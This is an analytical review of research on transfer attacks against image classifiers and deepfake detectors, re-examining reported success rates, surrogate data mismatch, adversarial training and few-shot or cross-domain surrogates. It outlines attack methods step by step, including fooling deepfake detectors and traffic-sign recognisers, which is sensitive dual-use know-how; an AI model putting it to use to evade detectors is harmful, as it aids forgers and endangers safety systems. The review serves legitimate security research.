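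Alecci and colleagues don't report the average drop in attack success from changing the data source alone. In their analysis of sources, they compare attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison can show which is easier but not how much a mismatch reduces the attacker's success.

For cats and dogs, the success rates in the two directions had almost the same distribution. For men and women, attacks on Google-trained targets were somewhat more successful. The surrogates may explain little of this difference, since the Google-trained models were less accurate on that task before any attack.

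To confirm the difference, the researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They report p = 0.01 for cats and dogs, the task where the curves almost overlap, and give no p-value for men and women. They may have mixed up the two tasks, or the test may have detected a real but tiny difference. Either way, their conclusion that surrogate data "might produce a drop" in success doesn't follow from this test.

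Their other results suggest that the source mattered less than the architecture. Attacks worked much better when surrogate and target had the same architecture, even when their pictures came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks had little success. The strongest attack, TI-FGSM, which searches for changes that still work when the picture shifts slightly, fooled the target almost every time on the men-and-women task in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. These are presumably the four with the same architecture, and two of them have different sources, so changing the search engine can't have reduced this attack's success much.

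The mismatch was mild, though, because both sets contained ordinary web photographs of the same subjects and had been cleaned by the same people. German and Belgian signs probably differ more than these two sets did, and German and American signs certainly do.

The attacks also altered the pictures heavily. Most could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same amount that Papernot and colleagues used on handwritten digits. The researchers required an average structural similarity of only 0.4, where 1 means identical. They also compared every computed attack with every simple edit, and the simple edit did better in 24% of the comparisons for bicycles and for cats, and in 30% for men and women. This happened most often when the architectures differed. Some of the computed attacks' remaining success in those conditions may therefore come from damage to the picture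 rather than from what the surrogate had learned.

### Rare classes are easier to attack

Alecci and colleagues report clearer results for class balance, from TI-FGSM attacks on the men-and-women task, where men were always the minority. When the target had trained on 20% men and 80% women, the attack reliably made it label men as women, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but making it label women as men was extremely difficult. As the target's training data became more balanced, making it label men as women became harder.

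The calculation for an ideal classifier with mismatched class frequencies partly explains this. Compared with balanced data, a 20/80 split lowers the log-odds of the rare class by about 1.39 for every picture and raises those of the common class by the same amount. Suppose a target trained on balanced data gives the correct class of a clear picture a probability of 99.9%, or log-odds of 6.9. With the 20/80 split, the log-odds are about 5.5 if the picture belongs to the rare class and 8.3 if it belongs to the common one. If each unit of change to the picture lowers the log-odds equally in both cases, the attacker needs about a third less change for the rare class than for the common one.

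This advantage comes from the imbalance in the target's data, and the attacker has it even if the surrogate's data has the same imbalance. The advantage could matter a lot in security, because malware and hate speech are often rare in a detector's training data, and an attacker usually wants the detector to misclassify them as the common, harmless class.

When surrogates were trained on imbalanced data, pictures from the common class needed larger changes than pictures from the rare class. An attacker who makes changes of the same size to both will alter the rare-class pictures more than necessary or the common-class pictures too little, so Alecci and colleagues recommend setting the size separately for each class.

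### Deepfake detectors that share their training data

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same framework to five detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or fake, and attacked them in three ways. FGSM changes every pixel in one step along the sign of the gradient, PGD takes several smaller steps, and FPBA also works on the picture's frequency spectrum, where many forgeries leave traces. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 9 out of 255.

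The researchers used two public collections. FaceForensics++ contains fakes made with four methods, and Celeb-DF-v2 contains fakes made with a different face-swapping method. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the targets misclassified.

| Surrogate and attacked pictures | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, FaceForensics++ pictures | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Other detector, FaceForensics++ pictures | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
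| Same detector, Celeb-DF pictures | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Other detector, Celeb-DF pictures | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers can do serious damage without access to the defender's data distribution. But they trained all five detectors on FaceForensics++, so every surrogate shared its target's training data, and they varied only the attacked pictures. In terms of traffic signs, their attacker trains a surrogate on the target's German training photographs and uses it to alter a picture of a Belgian sign. The attacker in the earlier example instead trains a surrogate on Belgian photographs and uses it to alter a picture of a German sign.

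The experiment is relevant to forgers, who may use a method the detector wasn't trained on, but it doesn't measure how much mismatched surrogate data reduces an attacker's success.

The "same detector" results on Celeb-DF are also odd. The surrogate there is the target itself, so these are white-box attacks, yet PGD's success fell from 99.6% to 65.1%. All three attacks succeeded slightly more often with another detector's gradients than with the target's own, the reverse of what one would expect. The researchers don't explain these results, which suggest that something other than the match between surrogate and target limited the attacks on these pictures.

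### What counts as a success

Serrano and colleagues define the success rate as the share of attacked pictures that the target misclassifies. They include pictures that the target misclassified before the attack, so the rate would be above zero even if the attack had no effect.

They report the area under the curve (AUC) on unaltered pictures, but not the error. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real picture. Without adversarial training, the average AUC was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ and 79.8% on Celeb-DF. If the scores of real and fake pictures followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would misclassify about 12% of pictures in FaceForensics++ and 28% in Celeb-DF.

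These error rates allow a rough correction. Let r be the reported success rate and e the error before the attack. If the attack never accidentally corrects a picture, its success on pictures that the target first got right is

(r − e) / (1 − e)

For PGD with another detector's gradients, this gives (0.898 − 0.12)/0.88 ≈ 88% on FaceForensics++ and (0.667 − 0.28)/0.72 ≈ 54% on Celeb-DF.

| Attack, made on another detector | Reported, FaceForensics++ | Reported, Celeb-DF | Corrected, FaceForensics++ | Corrected, Celeb-DF |
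|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8% | 66.7% | 88% | 54% |
| FGSM | 56.5% | 49.2% | 51% | 29% |
| FPBA | 59.9% | 51.5% | 54% | 33% |

The corrected figures are only estimates because they depend on the bell-curve assumption, but they show how much the definition of success could matter. Moving to new pictures lowered the success rates of FGSM and FPBA by 7 to 8 percentage points as reported, and by 21 to 22 points after correction. The detectors' ordinary mistakes on Celeb-DF may have hidden most of the drop.

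Other researchers count attack success differently. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) includes only fakes that the target classified correctly before the attack. It cites Serrano and colleagues for this practice, although their definition is different. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) includes only samples that every surrogate and every target classified correctly.

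Alecci and colleagues attacked only pictures that "the model" had classified correctly. They presumably meant the surrogate, because they made each set of 300 adversarial examples on one surrogate and tested the set on 24 targets. If so, a target could have misclassified some of the pictures before the attack.

A made-up example with 1,000 pictures shows the effect of these choices. Before the attack, the surrogate and the target both classify 700 pictures correctly. Only the surrogate is right on another 100, only the target on another 100, and neither on the last 100. The attack fools the target on 340 of the 700 pictures that both models had right and on 60 of the 100 that only the target had right. It corrects none of the target's mistakes.

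| Pictures counted | Used by | Rate with no attack | Rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Serrano and colleagues | 20% | 60% |
| Those the surrogate got right | Alecci and colleagues, apparently | 12.5% | 55% |
| Those the target got right | Mamede and colleagues | 0% | 50% |
| Those both got right | *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | 0% | 49% |

*Defense That Attacks* reports the target's accuracy on adversarial examples instead, so a lower number means a stronger attack. In this example, accuracy would fall from 80% to 40%.

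The definitions of success give similar results when the target is very accurate. If a sign recogniser is right 99% of the time on German signs, its own errors add at most one percentage point to the measured success rate. The differences grow when the pictures come from a new distribution, because the target then makes more mistakes. Counting those mistakes as successes therefore makes attacks on unfamiliar pictures look more successful than they are.

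### Adversarial training on unfamiliar pictures

Serrano and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. They retrained each detector from scratch on 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial pictures. The table shows the average success rate of the three attacks.

| Adversarial examples used in training | Same design, FaceForensics++ | Other design, FaceForensics++ | Same design, Celeb-DF | Other design, Celeb-DF |
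|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, made on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, every version of adversarial training greatly reduced the attacks' success. On Celeb-DF, most versions made the attacks more successful, and only training on FPBA examples helped in both columns. The researchers suspect that the detectors overfitted to the particular traces that the adversarial examples left in the training pictures. The detectors still did slightly better on unaltered Celeb-DF pictures, where their AUC rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%.

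The 1.1% figure is not evidence that the retrained detectors are safe against a white-box attack, because the researchers made all the test attacks on the original detectors and then tried them on the retrained ones. An attacker with access to a retrained detector would compute a new attack on it and might do much better.

The results look different in the paper's summary measure, the attack mitigation rate, which is the relative fall in success after adversarial training:

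(success before − success after) / success before

Serrano and colleagues report a mitigation rate of +10.3% for detectors trained on PGD examples and tested on Celeb-DF with the same design. They compare PGD's success rate before training (65.1%) with the average success rate of all three attacks after training (58.4%). Using the three-attack average for both gives (53.0 − 58.4)/53.0 ≈ −10%, which means the attacks succeeded more often on average after training. The same correction changes the rate for FPBA training from −4.4% to about +10%.

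Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it compares single attacks. They trained detectors on examples from two attacks and tested them on examples from the third. The table gives the results for the same design.

| Attack left out of training | FaceForensics++, before → after | Celeb-DF, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% → 29.7% | 65.1% → 68.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% → 29.7% | 48.4% → 55.5% |
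| FPBA | 85.8% → 35.7% | 45.5% → 64.1% |

The benefit of adversarial training thus extended to a new attack on familiar kinds of pictures, but not to new kinds of pictures. These results are better evidence than the mitigation rates, though they still include pictures that the detectors misclassified before the attack.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on pictures from Bing and Google, where the surrogates' training data differs from the target's. They compared nine training strategies and introduced a metric called the mitigation rate. This rate was negative in 20.53% of their evaluations, meaning that adversarial training had made the model more vulnerable.

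They report that these failures were concentrated where surrogate and target differed most. 32.00% occurred when architecture and balance differed but the source was the same, and 28.70% when all three differed. But these two conditions also had the most tests. For any target, 6 of the 24 surrogates match only its source and another 6 match it in none of the three, so each condition accounts for a quarter of the tests.

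Dividing each condition's share of the failures by its share of the tests gives failure rates that can be compared.

| Surrogate and target | Share of tests | Share of failures | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 50% | 51.9% | 21% |
| Different source | 50% | 48.1% | 20% |
| Same architecture | 33% | 18.7% | 12% |
| Different architecture | 67% | 81.3% | 25% |

By this measure, using a different source had no real effect, while using a different architecture doubled the failure rate. The failures were mostly minor in practice, since 73% of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time to begin with. Looking only at stronger attacks, Marchiori and colleagues found that adversarial training worked much less well on the men-and-women task if the source differed, but they saw less sign of this on the other two tasks. The models were also least accurate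 on the men-and-women task.

### Sixty detectors

Mamede and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of the data. They built 60 deepfake detectors, one for every combination of:

- six network designs (backbones), three of them convolutional networks and three transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
- five training sets, containing fakes made by face swapping, by face reenactment, by generating entire faces, by editing faces, or by all four.

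Each of the 60 detectors served as the surrogate for altering 2,000 fakes, with pixel values changed by at most 8 out of 255. The altered fakes were then tested on the other 59 detectors, giving 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. An attack counts as a success if the target recognised the original fake but accepted the altered version as authentic.

They used two attacks, AutoAttack (AA) and CW-EOT. AA combines several standard methods for pushing a picture across a known model's decision threshold. CW-EOT aims to cross the threshold by a margin, and computes its changes while randomly rotating, shifting and resizing the picture and adding noise to it, so that the changes don't depend on exact pixel positions. White-box success averaged 99.78% for AA and 99.96% for CW-EOT, even though most of the detectors had trained on only one family of fakes and were attacked on all four. This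 makes it harder to attribute the 65% white-box result of Serrano and colleagues on Celeb-DF to unfamiliar pictures alone.

The researchers held the surrogate's and the target's backbone and pretraining fixed to isolate the effect of training data. Suppose the surrogate is a ResNet34 and the target a Swin-T, both pretrained on ImageNet. Each could be trained on any of the four single-family sets, which gives 16 pairs, 4 with the same training data and 12 with different data. The researchers subtracted the attack's average success on the 12 mismatched pairs from its average success on the 4 matched pairs. They repeated this for all 132 usable combinations of backbones and pretraining, then averaged the differences. They left out detectors trained on all four families because that training set contains each of the others.

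| Shared by surrogate and target | Gain under AA, in percentage points | Gain under CW-EOT, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals for training data are 1.68 to 4.70 points under AA and 14.60 to 23.46 under CW-EOT, so the difference between the attacks is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also persisted when the researchers removed any one backbone or training set from the analysis.

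The mismatch lowered CW-EOT's success rate by 19 points, or roughly two thirds. Pairs with the same single-family training data had average success rates of 32%, 33%, 29% and 21%, depending on the family. The overall average was about 29%, which leaves about 10% for pairs with different data. AA's success rate fell by 3 points, which is still substantial because its average over all pairs was only 7.21%, against 19.52% for CW-EOT.

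Partial overlap in training data may avoid most of the loss. Under CW-EOT, attacks transferred between detectors trained on all four families and those trained on swapped, reenacted or generated faces succeeded 24% to 34% of the time, about the same as between detectors with identical data. The rate for edited faces was 13% to 14%. These are averages rather than matched comparisons, but they suggest that an attacker who can't identify the target's training data could do well by pooling several kinds, as with the multi-country collection of traffic signs.

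The experiment may understate the effect of a mismatch, because all 60 detectors used the same real faces and only the fakes differed. An attacker who also had to find other real faces might do worse. The detectors with matching data also used the same training pictures, so this experiment, like the Bing and Google one, didn't test a surrogate trained on new pictures from the same distribution. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

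### The best surrogate for each picture

The averages describe an attacker who picks a surrogate at random. Mamede and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" success rate, which counts a picture as a success if at least one of its altered versions fools the target. Their strict oracle excludes surrogates that have the target's backbone or whose training set includes all of the target's fakes. Its average success was 29.71% with AA, 62.59% with CW-EOT, and 64.48% with both.

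This is an upper bound because the oracle can use a different surrogate for each picture, whereas an attacker can't know in advance which version of a picture will work and can learn this only from the target's answers. Suppose one surrogate's attack works on pictures 1 to 3 out of ten, and another's works on pictures 4 to 6. An attacker who chooses either surrogate succeeds on 30% of the pictures, while the oracle's score is 60%.

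For a detector trained on one family of fakes, 30 surrogates pass the strict test, one for each combination of five backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three other families. With two attacks, the oracle has 60 versions of each picture to choose from. If 30 versions each had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% of the time. The measured rate for CW-EOT is well below that, at 62.59%, probably because attacks from many surrogates fail together on some pictures and some targets.

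The 64.48% is an upper bound only for attackers who choose from these surrogates and attacks; someone with a better surrogate could exceed it. It is a realistic estimate for a forger who can upload dozens of versions of the same picture and needs only one to get through. The averages are more informative for an attacker with a single attempt and no feedback, although a well-chosen surrogate should do better than a random one.

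The oracle results also don't show how much mismatched data alone reduces the attacker's success. Without the exclusions, AA reached 91.90% and CW-EOT 90.01%. The strict version excludes both similar backbones and similar data, which cuts the number of surrogates from 59 to 30 or 40, so some of the drop comes from having fewer attempts.

### Which disagreements are real

Alecci and colleagues conclude that attacks generally fail to transfer when training conditions differ, whereas Serrano and colleagues call them a credible threat even under severe mismatch. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Alecci and colleagues use "different dataset" to mean different training data, while Serrano and colleagues use it to mean different attacked pictures. Serrano and colleagues also count mistakes the detectors already made without an attack as successes.

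The same two causes explain only part of the gap between PGD's 67% success on Celeb-DF and the 7% and 20% averages of Mamede and colleagues. When surrogate and target have the same training data but different designs, PGD's corrected success on FaceForensics++ is about 88%, while CW-EOT averages about 29% between detectors with matching data. About half of the pairs behind the 29% differ in pretraining, which lowers success considerably. The five detectors that Serrano and colleagues chose may also be more alike than the 60 that Mamede and colleagues used, and the attacks are different. Nobody has run both attacks on both sets of detectors, so it's unclear how much each of these differences contributes.

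Demontis and colleagues found that attacks usually transfer better from simple surrogates. Alecci and colleagues say that their own results don't fit this, but the two findings are compatible. Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of the same type of classifier, whereas Alecci and colleagues measured complexity by the number of parameters, from 11 million for ResNet18 to 132 million for VGG. A ResNet and a VGG differ in many ways besides size.

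Results disagree on whether data or architecture matters more, even within a single experiment. With the same detectors, pictures and definition of success, sharing a backbone raised the attacker's success seven times as much as sharing training data under AA, but less than sharing training data under CW-EOT. The size of the mismatch probably matters too. A network learns much the same thing from cat photographs found through two different search engines, while swapped faces and fully generated faces contain different traces of forgery.

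When the mismatch is large and the attack transfers well, the best estimate is that using the wrong data reduces the attacker's success by two thirds. This estimate comes from one type of classifier, and part of the reduction may reflect the advantage the matched surrogates had from training on the target's exact pictures. The difference would probably be smaller if Belgian photographs were compared with new German ones instead of the company's own.

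## Can the attack work with a handful of images, or with images of something else?

An attacker may find only twenty suitable pictures, or none. *Copycat CNN* and Knockoff Nets addressed this by having the target label many unrelated pictures, but that takes thousands of queries. Researchers have also attacked image classifiers using very few images, or images of something else, with few or no queries. Some of these attacks worked surprisingly well, though the best-known figures hold only under particular conditions.

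### Why an ordinary surrogate fails on twenty pictures

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied a "no-box" setting, where the attacker can make no queries and has no pretrained model and at most 20 labelled pictures from two classes, including the picture to be altered.

An image network has millions of parameters, so it can overfit, memorising the labels of 20 pictures from whatever happens to separate them, such as a darker background. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that quickly fitted their training pictures, but on new pictures of the same two classes a VGG network scored 68.49% and a ResNet 63.65%, where guessing gives 50%. Standard remedies, such as training on distorted copies of the pictures, helped only a little. Image changes computed on an overfitted network rarely make another model misclassify the image.

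Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder. This network has an encoder, which turns a picture into a compact code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a picture. A plain auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input, which doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes one class from another. They therefore tried three harder tasks:

- **Rotation:** the network receives a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to output it upright.
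- **Jigsaw:** it receives a picture cut into four shuffled tiles and has to restore the original.
- **Prototypes:** the attacker picks one picture from each class as its prototype. The network has to turn every stop sign into the stop-sign prototype and every speed limit sign into the speed-limit prototype.

Only the prototype task uses labels. Its training loss is

L = (1/n) Σ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x^(yᵢ)‖²

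where x^(yᵢ) is the prototype for the class of picture xᵢ. The best version had 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes, attached to one encoder.

An auto-encoder has no class score for the attacker to lower, so Li and colleagues computed one from d₀ and d₁, the squared distances from the network's output to the two prototypes. The probability of class 0 is e^(−d₀)/(e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁)), which is 88% when d₀ = 1 and d₁ = 3, and 50% when they are equal. The attacker changes the picture to lower the probability of its true class, then takes further steps that push the encoder's code in the same direction.

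The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the altered pictures, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Training pictures | Targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder, jigsaw | 20 | 46.04% |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | 20 | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.94% |
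| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the targets' data | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

Li and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 with 300 steps of a basic method, apparently without the extra stage they used on the auto-encoders, so the last two rows don't show that 20 pictures are better than 1.2 million. They also allowed large changes, up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25 grey levels out of 255), while the deepfake experiments allowed 8 or 9 grey levels.

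The 20 pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, which has essentially the same distribution as its training set. The experiment therefore resembles an attack using twenty new German photographs rather than twenty Belgian ones. In Suya and colleagues' terms, the overlap is complete but the quantity is insufficient.

A test on a commercial service suggests that the lack of data matters more when the changes to the images have to be small. Li and colleagues trained surrogates on ten pictures of two people and used them to attack Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, which had identified all the original faces correctly.

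| Largest change per pixel value | Clarifai's accuracy, ten-picture surrogates | Clarifai's accuracy, surrogate trained on millions of faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.40% | 14.29% |
| 0.08 | 33.67% | 21.85% |

The gap grew from about 1 point to 12 when the limit fell by a fifth.

### Using only the first layers

In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept an ordinary classifier as the surrogate but used only its early, or shallow, layers. These layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which a network can learn from a few heavily distorted pictures. Later layers combine these features into classes and need far more data. A surrogate trained on little data may therefore resemble the target in its early layers, even if it classifies images poorly.

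The attacker chooses a guide picture from another class and alters the original until both pictures produce similar outputs in an early layer. For example, they could alter a picture of a stop sign until the layer's outputs for its edges and textures are similar to those for a speed limit sign.

The surrogate's early layers still differ from the target's. Sun and colleagues handle this by treating an error in the weights as a shift in the input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 in the surrogate and by 2.2 in the target. For an input of 10, the target's layer outputs 22, and the surrogate's would do the same for an input of 11. In general, if the target's weights are W + WA for some matrix A, then

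(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

The attacker doesn't know A, so they look for an altered picture x′ that stays close to the guide x_g even after the worst small shifts of both:

min over x′ of [max over Δ₁, Δ₂ of d(φ(x_g + Δ₁), φ(x′ + Δ₂))]

Here φ is the output of the early layers and d measures distance. Sun and colleagues call the method Error TransFormer (ETF). Like the flat minima of Zheng and colleagues, it favours changes that don't depend on exact details of the surrogate.

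They tested it on seven ImageNet classifiers, whose average accuracy before the attack was 66.99%. All surrogates were ResNet-18 networks, and the attacks used PGD with changes of up to 0.1.

| Surrogate's training pictures | Part of the surrogate attacked | Targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Final output | 50.31% |
| 1,000 | First layer | 26.69% |
| 1,000 | First layer, with ETF | 17.37% |
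| 1.2 million | Final output | 14.25% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that having only one picture per class weakens the attack by about 3 percentage points, which is the difference between the last two rows. That holds for PGD, but the strongest attack on the surrogate with full data reduced accuracy to 9.74%, which widens the gap to almost 8 points.

"One per class" is also only an average, because the paper describes the 1,000 pictures as a random sample from the validation set. A purely random draw would miss about 36% of the 1,000 classes.

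The targets misclassified a third of the pictures before any attack, which makes the gap look smaller. Assuming the attacks never corrected a mistake, those using 1,000 training pictures fooled the targets on about 74% of the pictures they had originally classified correctly. With full data, the figure was 79% for PGD and 85% for the strongest attack.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images either, because it also changes which layer the attacker uses. A fairer test repeats the ETF attack with different numbers of images.

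| Training pictures | Targets' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39.36% |
| 10 | 29.89% |
| 100 | 23.23% |
| 1,000 | 17.37% |
| 10,000 | 14.24% |

By this measure, each tenfold increase in the number of images, starting from 10, gained the attacker 3 to 7 points. Two images were enough to lower the targets' accuracy by 28 points.

Sun and colleagues report that their attack is much stronger than the no-box attack, which left the same seven classifiers with an average accuracy of 29.29%. But the individual figures behind that average are almost identical to those Li and colleagues published, and the two teams used different test pictures. One classifier, SENet, was 51.28% accurate in Sun and colleagues' test before any attack, but 87.00% accurate in Li and colleagues' test even after the weakest attack.

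Sun and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 target are more useful, because they compare all the attacks against the same starting accuracy. The target's accuracy fell from 69.43% to 16.97% with ETF, 24.53% with the no-box attack and 8.20% with the full-data surrogate. The full-data surrogate did worst against a version with adversarial training, whose accuracy fell from 55.62% to 29.13% with ETF, 39.62% with the no-box attack and 48.11% with the full-data surrogate. Sun and colleagues leave this for future work. One possible reason is that adversarial training stops the target from relying on the fine patterns that ordinary surrogates exploit.

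They also tried a surrogate pretrained on STL-10, photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and reduced the targets' accuracy to 15.96%. They call this data out of distribution, but the makers of STL-10 took its pictures from ImageNet. The surrogate was also a ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-18. Both facts make the result weak evidence about whether the attack works with unrelated data.

### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

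Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, used data much less like the target's. They trained a generator, which takes any picture and outputs an altered version, on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 pages of comics or 10,000 chest X-rays. They then used it to alter ImageNet photographs.

To train the generator, the attacker needs a finished classifier as well as pictures. For each batch of paintings, the attacker would:

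1. have the generator alter every painting;
2. limit each change to a fixed size, such as 10 grey levels out of 255;
3. give both the original and the altered painting to the classifier;
4. adjust the generator, but not the classifier, to widen the difference between the two sets of scores.

A generator can be trained on paintings even though an ImageNet classifier has no sensible label for them, because it only has to move the classifier's output away from what it was for the original picture. Naseer and colleagues found that comparing the classifier's scores for the original and altered pictures worked better than using only the scores for the altered one. With a generator trained on paintings and a ResNet-152 as the classifier, the comparison raised the success rate against a VGG-16 from 79.21% to 86.95%. They count an attack as successful if it changes the predicted label, whether or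 not the original label was right.

Their best-known result is a success rate of about 99% with paintings or comics, but the classifier used to train the generator had learned from ImageNet, and the target was either that same classifier or a very similar one. A generator trained with VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 98.97% of photographs when the generator had learned from paintings and 99.44% when it had learned from ImageNet. Against ResNet-152, which has a different design, the rates were 47.90% and 52.64%. The choice of pictures made little difference in either case, perhaps because the classifier used in training already contained the information about ImageNet that the attacker needed.

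Naseer and colleagues tested this by replacing the classifier with ChexNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The table shows the success rates on ImageNet photographs with pixel values changed by up to 10 out of 255.

| Pictures that trained the generator | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
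| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

With X-rays and ChexNet, the attack beat random noise by 17 points on the VGG-19 but by less than 4 on the other two targets. The paper's conclusion gives higher rates of about 88% and 72%, but for changes of up to 32 out of 255. Random noise of that size changed 40% to 61% of labels on its own.

Even this attacker may have benefited from ImageNet, because ChexNet was pretrained on ImageNet before being trained on X-rays. Its layers could therefore still respond to some of the patterns that the targets use.

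### Aiming for a class the surrogate doesn't have

All these attacks were untargeted. If the surrogate lacks the class that a targeted attack aims for, the attacker has no score for that class to raise. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, used a related class instead.

Suppose an attacker wants a German recogniser to report a sign that doesn't exist in Belgium. They would:

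1. send the recogniser clean pictures from each Belgian class and record its labels in a table;
2. find the Belgian class that it most often mistakes for the German sign, called the proxy;
3. alter a picture so that the surrogate sees the proxy, and hope that the recogniser sees the German sign.

This attack uses queries only in its first step. The attacker needs only the labels and sends no altered pictures until the attack itself. In their largest experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues sent all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, which would cost $50 to $100 at the prices Orekondy and colleagues quoted.

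An attacker might not need any queries. The tables looked much the same for different target networks trained on the same data, so Inkawhich and colleagues could choose pairs from one network's table and use them on others. Most of the pairs were also intuitive, such as lizards for snakes.

They divided 30 broad ImageNet classes between surrogates and targets, 15 each. They started only with pictures that the target had classified correctly, and limited changes to 16 out of 255. The table gives some of the averages over six targets.

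| Class the attacker wants | Proxy class | Any wrong label | The wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Clothing | Musical instrument | 42.5% | 8.9% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |

The target had often labelled boats as large vehicles, but making a picture look like a boat to the surrogate almost never produced that label. A strong association in the table is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed. Success also depended on the starting picture, since the snake attack worked on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

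These figures come from an attack on the surrogate's intermediate layers. Small extra classifiers use the features at each chosen layer to estimate whether the picture belongs to the proxy class. The attacker alters the picture to raise these estimates and move its features away from those of the original picture. An attack on the surrogate's final output produced the wanted label at most 14% of the time, averaged over the targets. The surrogate's exact class boundaries are of little use when the target has different classes.

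Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best results with the roughly 50% that targeted attacks reached on ImageNet when both models shared all their classes. But the models they attacked had only 15 classes, while a standard ImageNet classifier has 1,000, so a wrong answer was much more likely to be the class the attacker wanted. Both sets of images also came from ImageNet, so they were collected the same way even though they showed different subjects.

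Their test on Places365, a separate collection of images labelled by 365 kinds of scene, avoids both problems. The surrogates were trained on ImageNet. The researchers selected 20 promising pairs, 8 with the same class in both collections and 12 with related classes, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite". Averaging their published results gives a success rate of about 44% for the shared classes and 26% for the related ones. Having the same class helped, but an attacker who chose the pairs well could often succeed without it.

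In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that made no queries to the target, varying the shares of training images and classes that the surrogate and target had in common. Success didn't rise steadily with either kind of overlap and depended on the data set. To make the outcome more predictable for an attacker who gets only one attempt, they suggest randomly hiding some of the surrogate's classes while computing the change to an image, then averaging the results, so that the change doesn't rely on a class the target may lack.

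### Pretrained models bring their own data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used public CLIP models instead of training surrogates. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for a description. CLIP can classify a picture without further training (zero-shot classification) by picking the class whose description has the list closest to the picture's.

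Huang and colleagues computed a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. They adjusted it to make the numbers that encoders produce for each altered picture as different as possible, on average across several encoders, from those for the original. In the smallest version, they had 16 encoders and used 4 at each step. They favoured encoders that the pattern hadn't yet fooled and gave extra weight to those they had rarely chosen.

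The pattern was tested on nine other CLIP encoders and eight data sets, with pixel values changed by up to 12 out of 255. Success was measured as the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 50% to 20% counts as a 60% success rate.

| Surrogate encoders | Pictures used to compute the pattern | Average success | Success on German signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ImageNet | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| 16 | ImageNet | 69.2% | 89.3% |
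| 16 | MSCOCO | 65.4% | 82.4% |
| 64 | ImageNet | 75.6% | 89.4% |

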